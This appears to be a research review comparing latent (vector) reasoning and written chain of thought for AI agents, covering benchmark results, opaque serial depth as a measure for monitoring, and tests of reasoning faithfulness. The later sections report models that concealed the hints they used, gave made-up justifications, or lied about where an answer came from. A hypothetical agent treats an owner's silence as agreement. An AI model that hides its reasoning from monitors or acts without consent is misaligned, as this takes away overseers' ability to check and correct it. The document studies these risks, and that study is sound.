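With $L = 1.1$, the squared error after 50 steps is about 65,600 times its value after one step. With $L = 0.9$, it levels off at about five times its one-step value. So continuous thoughts needn't drift badly if training produces a network that shrinks errors from one step to the next.

Both reachability constructions deal with this by rounding, which in effect gives the vector some of the discreteness of tokens. The construction by Zhu and colleagues removes any node whose weight falls below a threshold, and the looped construction turns its entries back into zeros and ones.

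Tokens protect only against small errors. If the noise is large enough to turn "server 41" into "server 47", the mistake enters the text and the agent will build on it. Still, the protection is useful because slight errors do the most harm in names and numbers. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes VITAL, which reasons mostly in vectors but writes some tokens out. Numbers make up a much larger share of those tokens than of an ordinary chain of thought. On school maths problems, VITAL was more robust than Coconut to noise added to the hidden states.

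Tokens also make it easy to explore different lines of reasoning, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Xu and Sato prove that, if certain randomised methods are more powerful than their deterministic counterparts, this randomness lets written reasoning estimate some quantities that latent reasoning can't, such as the number of solutions to a problem. Their latent models have no randomness between output tokens, but developers can add it. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds controlled noise to continuous thoughts and trains the model with reinforcement learning. Over 32 attempts per problem, this model did better on average than the version that reasoned in tokens.

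Training is harder to fix. A model learning from existing text can process every position at once, because the earlier tokens are already there. With continuous thoughts, it has to compute each one before starting the next. *Parallel Continuous Chain-of-Thought with Jacobi Iteration* (Wu, Teng and Tu) reduces the delay by starting with a guess for every thought and improving them all together over several rounds. There are also no human examples of continuous thoughts to learn from, whereas people have written down a great deal of their reasoning.

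Most of these are reasons to use tokens, which don't have to be words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes reasoning in abstract tokens, which aims to gain the efficiency of latent reasoning while keeping a discrete vocabulary. An agent that planned this way would keep the error correction and the sampling, but the finance manager still couldn't read its plan.

### From graphs to subgoals

These theorems concern problems in which the model starts with all the facts, and none of them is about an agent's subgoals. The cloud-bill agent must gather facts through tool calls and messages, and it can't know whether an owner agrees until the owner replies. In Xu and Sato's terms, each reply adds to the depth of the task, and continuous thoughts won't make the replies arrive sooner.

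Subgoals also contain little information. Choosing one of 1,000 possible next subgoals takes about 10 bits, which would fit in a single token. The whole five-line plan is about 40 tokens, or 680 bits at most. It can be that short because the manager and the model can both roughly interpret an instruction to confirm something with an owner. Putting a subgoal into words probably loses much more information when the subgoal is hard to describe, like the exact grip and posture that a robot's planning model might pass to the model that moves its hands.

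For a plan like the cloud-bill one, most of what the text leaves out is the search that produced it. Suppose the agent compares twenty orders in which to shut down 200 connected servers and writes down only the best one. The plan omits the other nineteen and how close they came, so if a server's owner refuses, the agent may have to repeat much of the search. A vector might have kept the others, and this is where a latent plan seems most likely to help. But an agent can also write down its second choice and its doubts. A note like "Idle for four weeks, month end not checked" takes about ten tokens and would have been enough to save the payroll server.

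## How large are the measured gains from latent planning?

Most of the measurements come from reasoning problems, in which a model has all the facts and only has to work out the answer. In a smaller group of experiments, simulated robots and agents in grid worlds receive latent subgoals, or a planning agent passes its hidden states to other agents. Speed gains are fairly consistent, but accuracy gains vary a lot, and several shrink under a stricter comparison.

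### Coconut on logic and maths

In 2024, Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained another copy to reason in text. At stage $k$ of Coconut's training, $k \times c$ continuous thoughts replaced the first $k$ written steps, with $c = 2$ for maths and $c = 1$ for logic. The logic puzzles had up to six steps, so training on them took six stages, and by the last stage all the reasoning was latent.

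When Hao and colleagues skipped this schedule and trained only on the final stage, Coconut did no better than a copy of GPT-2 trained to answer without any reasoning.

They built one of the puzzle sets, ProsQA, to require planning. It gives the model statements about made-up categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of statements that leads to the right conclusion among many that lead elsewhere. The other tests were ProntoQA, an easier logic set, and GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems. The token counts below include continuous thoughts.

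| GPT-2 trained to use | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25 tokens) | 98.8% (93 tokens) | 77.5% (49 tokens) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8 tokens) | 99.8% (9 tokens) | 97.0% (14 tokens) |
| Coconut's schedule, but no continuous thoughts | 21.6% (2 tokens) | 99.9% (3 tokens) | 95.5% (8 tokens) |
| No reasoning | 16.5% (2 tokens) | 93.8% (3 tokens) | 76.7% (8 tokens) |

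On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by 19.5 points, but a model trained on the same schedule without continuous thoughts beat written reasoning by 18. So nearly all of the gain came from the training, and the continuous thoughts added about 1.5 points. Written reasoning was also a weak baseline, scoring barely higher than no reasoning. The model that reasoned in text often followed a path to a dead end and then generated a nonexistent link to continue.

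This fits what Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on similar puzzles, where latent models almost always kept their answers after losing their continuous thoughts.

The maths results are the better evidence that continuous thoughts improve performance. Accuracy was 12.5 points higher with them than with the training schedule alone. Coconut still scored 8.8 points below written reasoning, though it used only a third as many tokens. That could suit some products that need speed more than accuracy.

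It's hard to know how far these results carry over to large models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a later study of Coconut and the related method CODI, used GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion.

### Looped models and the question of equal compute

Huginn, a larger looped model from Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens, with 32 loops on average. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, it solved none of the GSM8K problems with one loop and 42% with 32. It needed fewer loops on easier tests. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, it came close to its best score after eight loops.

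A model trained to use 32 loops will do badly with one, so Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that never looped. After 180 billion tokens each, Huginn scored 10.2% on GSM8K and the twin 2.2%. Both trained on the same data, but Huginn used more compute because it ran each token through 132 layers, compared with the twin's eight. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much compute as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training text, scored 66%.

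*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* presented the Ouro models eight months later. They use four loops and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The two versions, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, performed about as well as ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Controlled experiments suggested that looping helped the models combine facts rather than store more of them. That could suit an agent, which can look up facts with its tools.

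Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, object to comparisons like this one. Looping a whole model $N$ times in training multiplies the compute by roughly $N$, and a developer could have used that compute to train an ordinary model with $N$ times the parameters. On this view, the larger Ouro model should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters, so matching models of up to 12 billion is little better than an ordinary model would do with the same training compute. Ouro does save memory, since only 2.6 billion parameters have to be stored. Gao and colleagues apply the same rule to Huginn and compare it with a 112-billion-parameter model. That seems too harsh, because fewer than half of Huginn's parameters are inside the loop.

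They then built a looped model, Loopie, to outperform an ordinary model on equal terms. The larger version is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores 20 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion for each token. It runs each layer twice before the next. The baseline is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion per token.

The main part of the training compute grows as

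$$C \propto L D^2 R$$

where $L$ is the number of stored layers, $D$ the width of the vectors and $R$ the number of loops. The baseline has 48 layers, a width of 2,048 and no looping. Loopie has 27 layers, a width of 2,304 and two loops:

$$\frac{27 \times 2304^2 \times 2}{48 \times 2048^2 \times 1} \approx 1.42$$

So Loopie does about 42% more of this computation than the baseline. Gao and colleagues still call the two compute-matched, because a training step takes about the same time for both on the same hardware. Loopie stores fewer layers, which frees up memory and lets each chip process twice as many sequences at once and work more efficiently. Gao and colleagues used the time saved to make the model wider. Matching models by training time is reasonable for a developer who rents chips by the hour, but Loopie's advantage depends on the hardware and might shrink if the baseline could free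 up memory in some other way.

Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks trailed the baseline's early in training, overtook it after about 600 billion tokens and was still higher at 800 billion. Four pairs of smaller models gave the same result. This is better evidence for looping than Huginn or Ouro provides, but the benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense and short reasoning questions, and none tests whether a model can plan a long task.

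### Why two loops instead of 32?

The number of loops fell from 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie, in about a year and a half. One reason is that each extra loop helps less than the one before. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy followed

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

where $D$ here means the total depth, counting repeats. Going from one loop to two adds a certain amount of accuracy. Adding the same amount again takes four loops, and then eight, while the cost doubles each time. Thirty-two loops would bring five of these gains for about 32 times the compute.

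That might be fine in a research project, but in a large training run the developer could use the same compute for more data or a bigger model. Gao and colleagues found that looping compared best with adding new layers when it used two loops. They don't rule out more loops where running the model is cheap.

The most important result for agents comes from coding. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model with one to four loops, each on 18 trillion tokens. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes real problems in software projects. The one-loop model fixed 43.0% of the problems, the two-loop model 64.4%, and the three-loop model only 27.6%. On a related benchmark, Multi-SWE, the second loop raised the score from 14.0 to 31.0.

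A gain of 21 points from a second loop is very large, but some of it may come simply from extra computation, since the two-loop model runs every token through its layers twice. Users would hardly notice the extra computation because the loops run in parallel. To make this possible, the design uses a shortcut that starts a token's second loop from the previous token's result instead of its own. Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch this causes and found it about equally large at every loop, while the benefit of looping shrank. They think this is why the three-loop model did so badly. If they are right, its poor performance is weak evidence about models that loop without the shortcut.

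All of these looped models could still reason in text. In the last stage of its training, Loopie could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. After that stage, it scored 92.1% on AIME 2024, a school maths competition, against 90.1% for a similar Qwen model pre-trained on about ten times as much text. The experiments show that looping can improve a model that reasons in text.

### Latent subgoals in small worlds

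LAGO, the system in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, uses subgoals that are latent from the start. Given an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon", it predicts five vectors that represent what the agent should see a fifth of the way there, two fifths of the way, and so on. It then tests sequences of ten actions in an internal model of the world and picks one whose predicted results pass close to those vectors.

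LAGO's best-known result comes from Kingdom, a grid world where stepping into water ends the attempt. With the target ten steps away, LAGO succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations. The imitation policy's success rate fell from 90% on the shortest routes to 1% on the longest, because it chose each action directly and had no way to plan around the water.

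The size of the gap depends on the task. In a simpler world with two rooms, both methods succeeded every time. When a robot arm had to move a cube, LAGO succeeded more often than the other method at the two shortest distances but less often at the two longest, where the success rates were 29% versus 45% and 11% versus 40%. LAGO probably had trouble predicting what would happen when the arm gripped the cube, which would limit how much good subgoals could help.

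Another test varied the number of subgoals. LAGO failed in both tested worlds when it had only one subgoal, and its performance levelled off from five onwards. This is good evidence that breaking up the task helped, but not that the subgoals had to be vectors, because none of the methods LAGO was compared with wrote its subgoals in words. A fair comparison would be with a method that uses the same internal model and search but writes its subgoals in words, such as "go north until you are past the pond". Written subgoals might do worse, since an exact position near the water is easier to show in a picture than to describe in a sentence, but the experiment didn't measure how much worse.

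In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) report an even more lopsided result. They trained models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. The models were not given the agents' subgoals, but in the grid world simple classifiers could identify them from the models' hidden states. A second network then learned to adjust the hidden states. Each adjustment steered the model toward one location and stayed in place until it was time to head for the next.

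Kobayashi and colleagues then gave the system longer tasks and rewarded it only for visiting every location in the right order. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies one action at a time, had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task at random, and it learned nothing in a million attempts. Reinforcement learning on the adjustments reached a high success rate.

Suppose a task can be solved with 60 moves, each chosen from four options, or equivalently with five subgoals, each chosen from the same eight. There are more than $10^{36}$ sequences of moves but only 32,768 sequences of subgoals, so random guessing will find the right subgoals fairly soon.

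This arithmetic would be the same if the eight subgoals were sentences. In one comparison that supports this reading, Kobayashi and colleagues forced the system to pick a new adjustment at every step, so that it remained latent but no longer had lasting subgoals. It started well and then failed to learn. Lasting subgoals seem to be essential, and a language-model agent that writes "confirm with each owner" already has them. The latent method's contribution is that it discovered the subgoals by itself, from unlabelled behaviour. That could be valuable in robotics, where people may not know how to describe the useful subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage because their setup was so controlled.

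### When a planner passes on its hidden states

LatentMAS, from Zou and colleagues, allows the most direct comparison, since the same team of agents can communicate in text or through their KV caches. They tested it on nine benchmarks of maths, science, common sense and coding, mainly with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reported accuracy gain of up to 14.6% is the average advantage over a single model working alone. The average gain over the same team communicating in text was 2.8% for a chain of agents that starts with a planner and 4.6% for a team of specialists whose work a final agent combines.

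The individual results are mixed. The planner's team gained 5.4 points on one coding benchmark with the largest model and lost 1.6 points on GSM8K with the smallest model. Its 3.4-point gain on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, amounts to one more correct answer.

The gain in speed is much clearer. The latent teams finished about four times as fast as the text teams and wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens, but they were often still slower than one model working alone. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model took 266 seconds alone, 703 in a latent team and 2,059 in a text team.

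Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the last agent in the chain uses what the others have worked out by giving it the cache from a different question. If the planner's reasoning about the original question helped, the swap should have lowered the score. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge with all three sizes of Qwen3, and on the medical questions of MedQA with the middle size, they could rule out an effect as large as the 2.8-point gain that Zou and colleagues report. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by 0.4. The agent benefited from having some normal cache in front of its own, but it hardly mattered which question that cache came from.

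This undermines the idea that these teams do well because their agents pass rich thoughts to each other. The channel can still carry information, though. Cheng and colleagues also showed one agent four made-up facts that the other agent needed. With the right cache, the 8-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly. With a cache that lacked the needed facts, it scored 23% to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. On ordinary benchmarks, every agent sees the whole question, so the last agent needs little information from the others.

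Real agents' work is more like the test with the made-up facts. If one cloud-bill agent contacts the owners and another shuts down the servers, the first has to tell the second who agreed. A cache can carry that information, but so can a short list of names. When Cheng and colleagues put the made-up facts straight into the second agent's prompt, it was again right every time. With a model from another developer, Mistral, accuracy was 84% to 86% with the cache and nearly 100% with the prompt. They included the prompt only to check that the questions were answerable, so this isn't a proper comparison of text and caches, but it suggests that using text sacrifices little accuracy when the message is short and factual.

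Sending a whole cache also means transferring a lot of data. *Beyond tokens*, a survey of these methods, lists this as LatentMAS's main limitation. It would matter most for agents on different machines.

### Speed and accuracy side by side

An agent like the cloud-bill one spends very little of its time writing the plan. The plan is about 40 tokens long, whereas the text teams in the LatentMAS experiments wrote between about 1,700 and 54,000 tokens per question. Almost all of the possible time saving is in the deliberation before the plan, so a developer could make that part latent and keep the five-line written plan with almost no loss of speed.

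In the table, "reasoning" means the model had all the facts and had to find an answer, and "planning" means it had to choose subgoals and act on them.

| System | Kind of task | Compared with | Accuracy | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut (GPT-2) | Reasoning: ProsQA | Written reasoning | 97.0% against 77.5%, but 95.5% with no continuous thoughts | 14 tokens against 49 |
| Coconut (GPT-2) | Reasoning: GSM8K | Written reasoning | 34.1% against 42.9% | 8 tokens against 25 |
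| Huginn (3.5 billion) | Reasoning: GSM8K | Twin without loops, same data | 10.2% against 2.2% | Far more compute |
| Ouro (2.6 billion) | Reasoning: various | Ordinary models of up to 12 billion | About equal | Less memory, similar compute |
| Loopie (20 billion) | Reasoning: eight benchmarks | Ordinary model of 30 billion | Higher by the end of training | Same training time, about 42% more computation |
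| LoopCoder-v2 (7 billion) | Coding agent: SWE-bench Verified | Same model with one loop | 64.4% against 43.0% | Similar waiting time, more computation |
| LAGO | Planning: grid world, ten steps | Imitation policy without subgoals | 84% against 30% | No comparison with written subgoals |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Planning: grid world and simulated robot | Reinforcement learning on single actions | High success against almost none | Learned within a million attempts |
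| LatentMAS (4 to 14 billion) | Reasoning, in teams of agents | Same teams using text | 2.8% and 4.6% higher on average | About four times as fast, 71% to 84% fewer tokens |

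## How much can a model plan before it must write something down?

Looping and continuous thoughts let a model do more work, and perhaps more planning, before it writes its next word. To measure how much, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation without a readable step.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by treating a network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate can, for example, add or multiply two numbers, or apply a function to one number. Depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, as in Xu and Sato's comparison. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In general, a sum of $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

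Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \in C} \; \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a giant lookup table with an answer for every possible input would make almost any network look shallow.

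The next step is to mark the readable points in the whole computation, including the prompt and the output. Each readable point $u$ has a function $f^u$ that produces it from other readable points. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these functions:

$$\max_{u} \; \mathrm{Depth}(f^u)$$

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is impractical, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Take Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Most of its depth comes from long sums. In 22 of the layers, the model looks back over at most 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four cover the whole text and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in a token and scoring the vocabulary at the end add 48:

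$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490$$

The largest Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters and a depth bound of 11,662. The bound is only 2.6 times as high with about 27 times the parameters, because much of the extra computation happens in parallel.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds in seconds, though these are about 28% higher than the bounds worked out by hand. Their results suggested that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than ordinary ones, but the comparison was uneven because the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and 512 tokens of text, while the ordinary model had 48 layers and 128,000 tokens. Later figures from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) suggest the opposite: 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary one with 31 billion.

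### What counts as readable?

Deciding whether a person can understand the contents of a point in the model's computation takes judgement, and the decision can change the result enormously. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether someone who sees only those contents can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is whether training pushed the contents towards imitating human writing, in which case they probably mean what they appear to mean. This argument is weaker if training also rewarded the contents for helping the model solve problems.

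DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over as many as 48 rounds, passing on both a draft in words and a set of vectors after each round. Engels and colleagues put its depth at 608,016 if the states between rounds are treated as unreadable, but only 23,571 if they are treated as readable.

To find out which figure was more realistic, they reduced the vectors to blends of likely tokens. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% didn't harm performance on maths, science and coding tests, and most of those tokens were close guesses at the final text. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma. The model's drafts are still harder to follow than ordinary written reasoning, because a reader can see that a draft changed but not why.

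### One model, three designs

Suppose Google made two variants of Gemma 3 1B. One runs all 26 layers twice before each token, which gives it a depth of $2 \times 4{,}442 + 48 = 8{,}932$. The other feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, as Coconut does, so it writes nothing readable between passes.

| Length of the run | Ordinary model | Looped twice | Hidden state passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
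| 1 pass | 4,490 | 8,932 | 4,490 |
| 40 passes | 4,490 | 8,932 | 179,600 |
| 1,000 passes | 4,490 | 8,932 | 4,490,000 |

Forty tokens is about the length of the cloud-bill plan. The depths in the last column are slightly too high, because a continuous thought is not converted into a vocabulary token. But looping still raises the depth only once, while passing on the hidden state raises it with every step.

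Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive similar results for other designs with $L$ layers, vectors of width $D$ and $T$ tokens:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| $T_c$ unreadable continuous thoughts | $L\,T_c(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between tasks | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

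A recurrent network passes a vector from one token to the next within the same layer. A path through it can go up a layer or along to the next token, but never back down, so with 26 layers and 1,000 tokens the longest path is about 1,026 steps. Each continuous thought starts again at the bottom layer, which makes the longest path about 26,000 steps. The row on memory applies to agents that repeat the same job. If the cloud-bill agent stored vectors each month and read them back the next, the chain of steps could keep growing for as long as the company used the agent.

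Theory also gives a reason to expect depth to limit planning. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size can't solve the standard planning problem of choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. As with reachability, a model may still be able to solve small cases, such as a five-line plan, in one pass.

### A version for companies to report

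In September 2026 Redwood Research published a more specific version, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out as a paper in November. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ gates. More work fits into each gate, so the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954 with no change to the model. Depths from the two methods therefore aren't comparable. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the new depth is roughly

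$$L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

They also replace the open question of what is readable with three conditions. The model must have learned its outputs from material people can understand, such as text or code. The developer must not have added other kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens. The developer also must not have retrained the model to use its words as a code for other data, such as its hidden states.

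A company can check these conditions before training begins, so it could reject a design early. But the measure ignores how clear the text is, so reinforcement learning could turn a model's reasoning into gibberish without changing its depth. The new rule is stricter in places. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat a blend of several likely tokens as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not.

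If an agent reasons, keeps notes and messages other agents only in text, its whole run is no deeper than a single pass. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. It estimates that depth would grow by about 22% a year if training compute kept growing fivefold annually. At that rate, depth would double in about three and a half years, while looping a model twice would double it immediately.

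A long chain of steps doesn't always show that a model can plan. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, 12,200 of the steps come from repeatedly rescaling sets of 16 numbers, which uses nothing the model learned in training. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the depth measure.

### When the cache lets depth build up

A cap on the number of loops per token may not cap the depth of a whole run. A looped model reuses its layers, so its first loop can use what a later loop stored for an earlier token, which the first layers of an ordinary transformer cannot do. Some designs allow this to save memory.

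Geiping and colleagues describe such a scheme for Huginn. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has room to store the results of only five. Loop 6 overwrites the result of loop 1, loop 7 overwrites that of loop 2, and so on. The first loop for the next token therefore reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop. The model can build on that result for five more loops and pass it on again.

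Each token therefore adds about five loops to the longest path. After 1,000 tokens the path runs through about 5,000 loops, although no token gets more than ten. If each loop ran all of Gemma 3 1B's layers, the depth would be about 22 million, compared with about 44,000 if the path were limited to ten loops.

The objection applies only if early loops can read what later loops stored for previous tokens. If every loop has its own storage and reads only from the same loop or earlier ones, the cap holds. The objection also requires the model to process tokens one at a time, as it does when writing. When it reads a prompt in parallel, all the tokens go through loop 1 together, before loop 6 has stored anything.

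Even then, the model has to learn to use the path, and Geiping and colleagues added the sharing to Huginn without training the model for it. The model must also keep producing tokens to get more loops, though these could be filler unrelated to its real reasoning. The definition of opaque serial depth can account for all this if it is applied to the whole run. A company could miss this extra depth if it reports the figure for one token without explaining how its cache works.

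### How much depth is too much?

Fabien Roger proposes one limit in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. Roger considers an AI to no longer rely primarily on text if it can do more than 100,000 serial operations without putting the information into words, counting only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. GPT-3 needs about 400 of these per pass, so the limit allows about 250 passes. By the formula from Sheffield and colleagues, one pass of GPT-3 has a depth of about 8,000 gates, so 250 passes have a depth of about 2 million.

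Gemma 3 1B needs about 104 heavy operations per pass, so the variant that passes on its hidden state could have about 960 continuous thoughts before reaching the limit. It could work out the whole cloud-bill plan in 40 of them and still count as relying on text. Roger estimates that a human brain could do 100,000 serial operations in a minute and 40 seconds, which is enough time for a person to think of a plan like that. Roger wrote the criterion to settle a forecasting question, not as a safety limit.

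Roger's limit is equivalent to about 24,000 GPT-3 layers. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks much smaller depths would matter, perhaps in the hundreds. Irving probably meant layers, since one pass of GPT-3 already has hundreds of heavy operations. Looping the 62-layer Gemma 3 four times would give 248 layers, which might already worry Irving but is far below Roger's limit.

The essay *categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* favours a rule against recurrence in hidden states, whatever the depth. It compares an unspecified threshold to a speed limit with no number and points out that leading companies don't publish their layer counts. It acknowledges the usual reply that 128 layers looped eight times are no harder to monitor than 1,024 separate layers.

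That may be true of two finished models, but loops are much easier to add after training than layers. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn with 64 loops after training it with 32 on average, whereas a developer who wants more layers has to train them. This is a good reason to treat looping with more suspicion than its current depth suggests. A complete ban would still need exceptions for models such as Mamba, which passes a vector from token to token but, as Redwood Research notes, computes results that a fairly shallow circuit can also compute.

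### What models do with the depth they have

Developers can also test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates models' time horizons without chain of thought (no-CoT). A model's time horizon is usually the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model has a no-CoT horizon of two minutes if, without writing any reasoning, it solves half of the problems that take people two minutes.

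Gould and colleagues found that open models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the horizon. They aren't confident in the exact figure, because the models also differed in other ways. If the figure is right, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long, which somewhat supports Irving's view that modest increases matter. Repeating the same layers would probably help less than adding new ones.

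In a narrower kind of test, the model reads a long list of small updates, such as "b = b − d", and must give a final value without writing out any steps. Multiplication and division can let a model guess the result without doing every step, so swaps and simple operations on bits make a better test. GPT-6 Astra does much better on such tests than OpenAI's earlier models, although OpenAI says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

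Sheffield and colleagues explain several problems with these tests. Nobody can run them until the model exists. A model may also score badly because it didn't try hard or because it hid its ability. Fine-tuning can bring out more of that ability, but it can also teach the model something new. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't plan silently, although a high score is good evidence that it can do at least that much.

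A depth bound is an upper limit on serial steps, and a model may use far fewer. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) cites earlier research showing that even small transformers could learn to plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass when their training mixed short problems with long ones. In the paper's own experiments, each model trained on problems of one fixed depth and got credit only if every step was right. These models learned to plan far fewer steps ahead, so training can leave much of a network's depth unused.

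Ordinary models plan a little without writing. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), models in the Qwen3 family can represent a word they will use later and choose the preceding words to fit it, and larger models do this better. For longer reasoning, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used a model's hidden states to predict its later steps. The right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, but predicting further ahead worked only on tasks with a regular pattern.

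An agent doesn't need to plan far ahead in every pass, because it gets new text after each tool call and can do a little more unwritten planning before the next one. The cloud-bill agent might never work out a long scheme in a single pass, but it can quickly decide that an owner who hasn't replied won't object.

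## Do written plans match what the agent does?

A written plan can be unfaithful. For example, the cloud-bill agent might write "confirm with each owner" but count silence as a yes. Sceptics think unfaithful plans are normal, and that a model's text was never its real plan. Most experiments on this question study reasoning text in general, but in 2026 several research groups tested agents' plans directly.

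### Hints that models used without mentioning

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models disclose what influenced them. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had picked A. After confirming that the models were using the hints, it checked whether their reasoning mentioned them. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

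The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings its reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time, and often gave a made-up justification for the wrong answer. Training Claude on hard maths and coding problems increased disclosure at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another.

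Reasoning can also be hard to read. Guan, Wang and colleagues note in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's monitoring tests, that by the end of 2025 some models were writing chains of thought with odd grammar or tokens. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that even a trace that is coherent from line to line may skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. The finance manager might read such a plan without noticing that anything is missing.

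Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens in hidden states and that the written text shows only part of it. For example, researchers can use hidden states to predict whether a model's answer will be correct before the model writes it, and adjusting a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Wang also cites evidence that continuous thoughts can outperform written reasoning on search problems, but most of the gain on such puzzles from Coconut, a continuous-thought method, came from its training schedule, which weakens that evidence.

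A rival explanation is that writing helps only because it gives the model more computation. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens provide much of the same benefit. Wang thinks the extra computation explains some results but can't explain why particular hidden states matter so much.

Wang makes an exception for systems that need written steps, including tool plans that people can inspect, to do their work. If one component of the cloud-bill agent writes the plan and another works only from that text, the text affects what the agent does, whatever happened in the planner's hidden states.

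### What if the model needs the text?

Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning. Korbak sees the same flaw in other tests of faithfulness.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a harder version of the test. METR used maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, with whole-number answers that they were unlikely to guess. It then added clues that took varying amounts of work to decode. One clue was an email thread saying that the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the models to use without written reasoning, and METR found only three of these runs in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps it took to decode it.

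METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's, because a model could pass by showing its main steps without admitting that it had been given a clue. In one of METR's examples, a model decodes the clue "7 + 8 * 2" step by step but claims to have seen the sum in a dream. That reasoning contains a lie, but a monitor would still notice something strange.

METR also gave another model, o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. This model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The main weakness is that METR had to use an unnatural prompt because the models often ignored the clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

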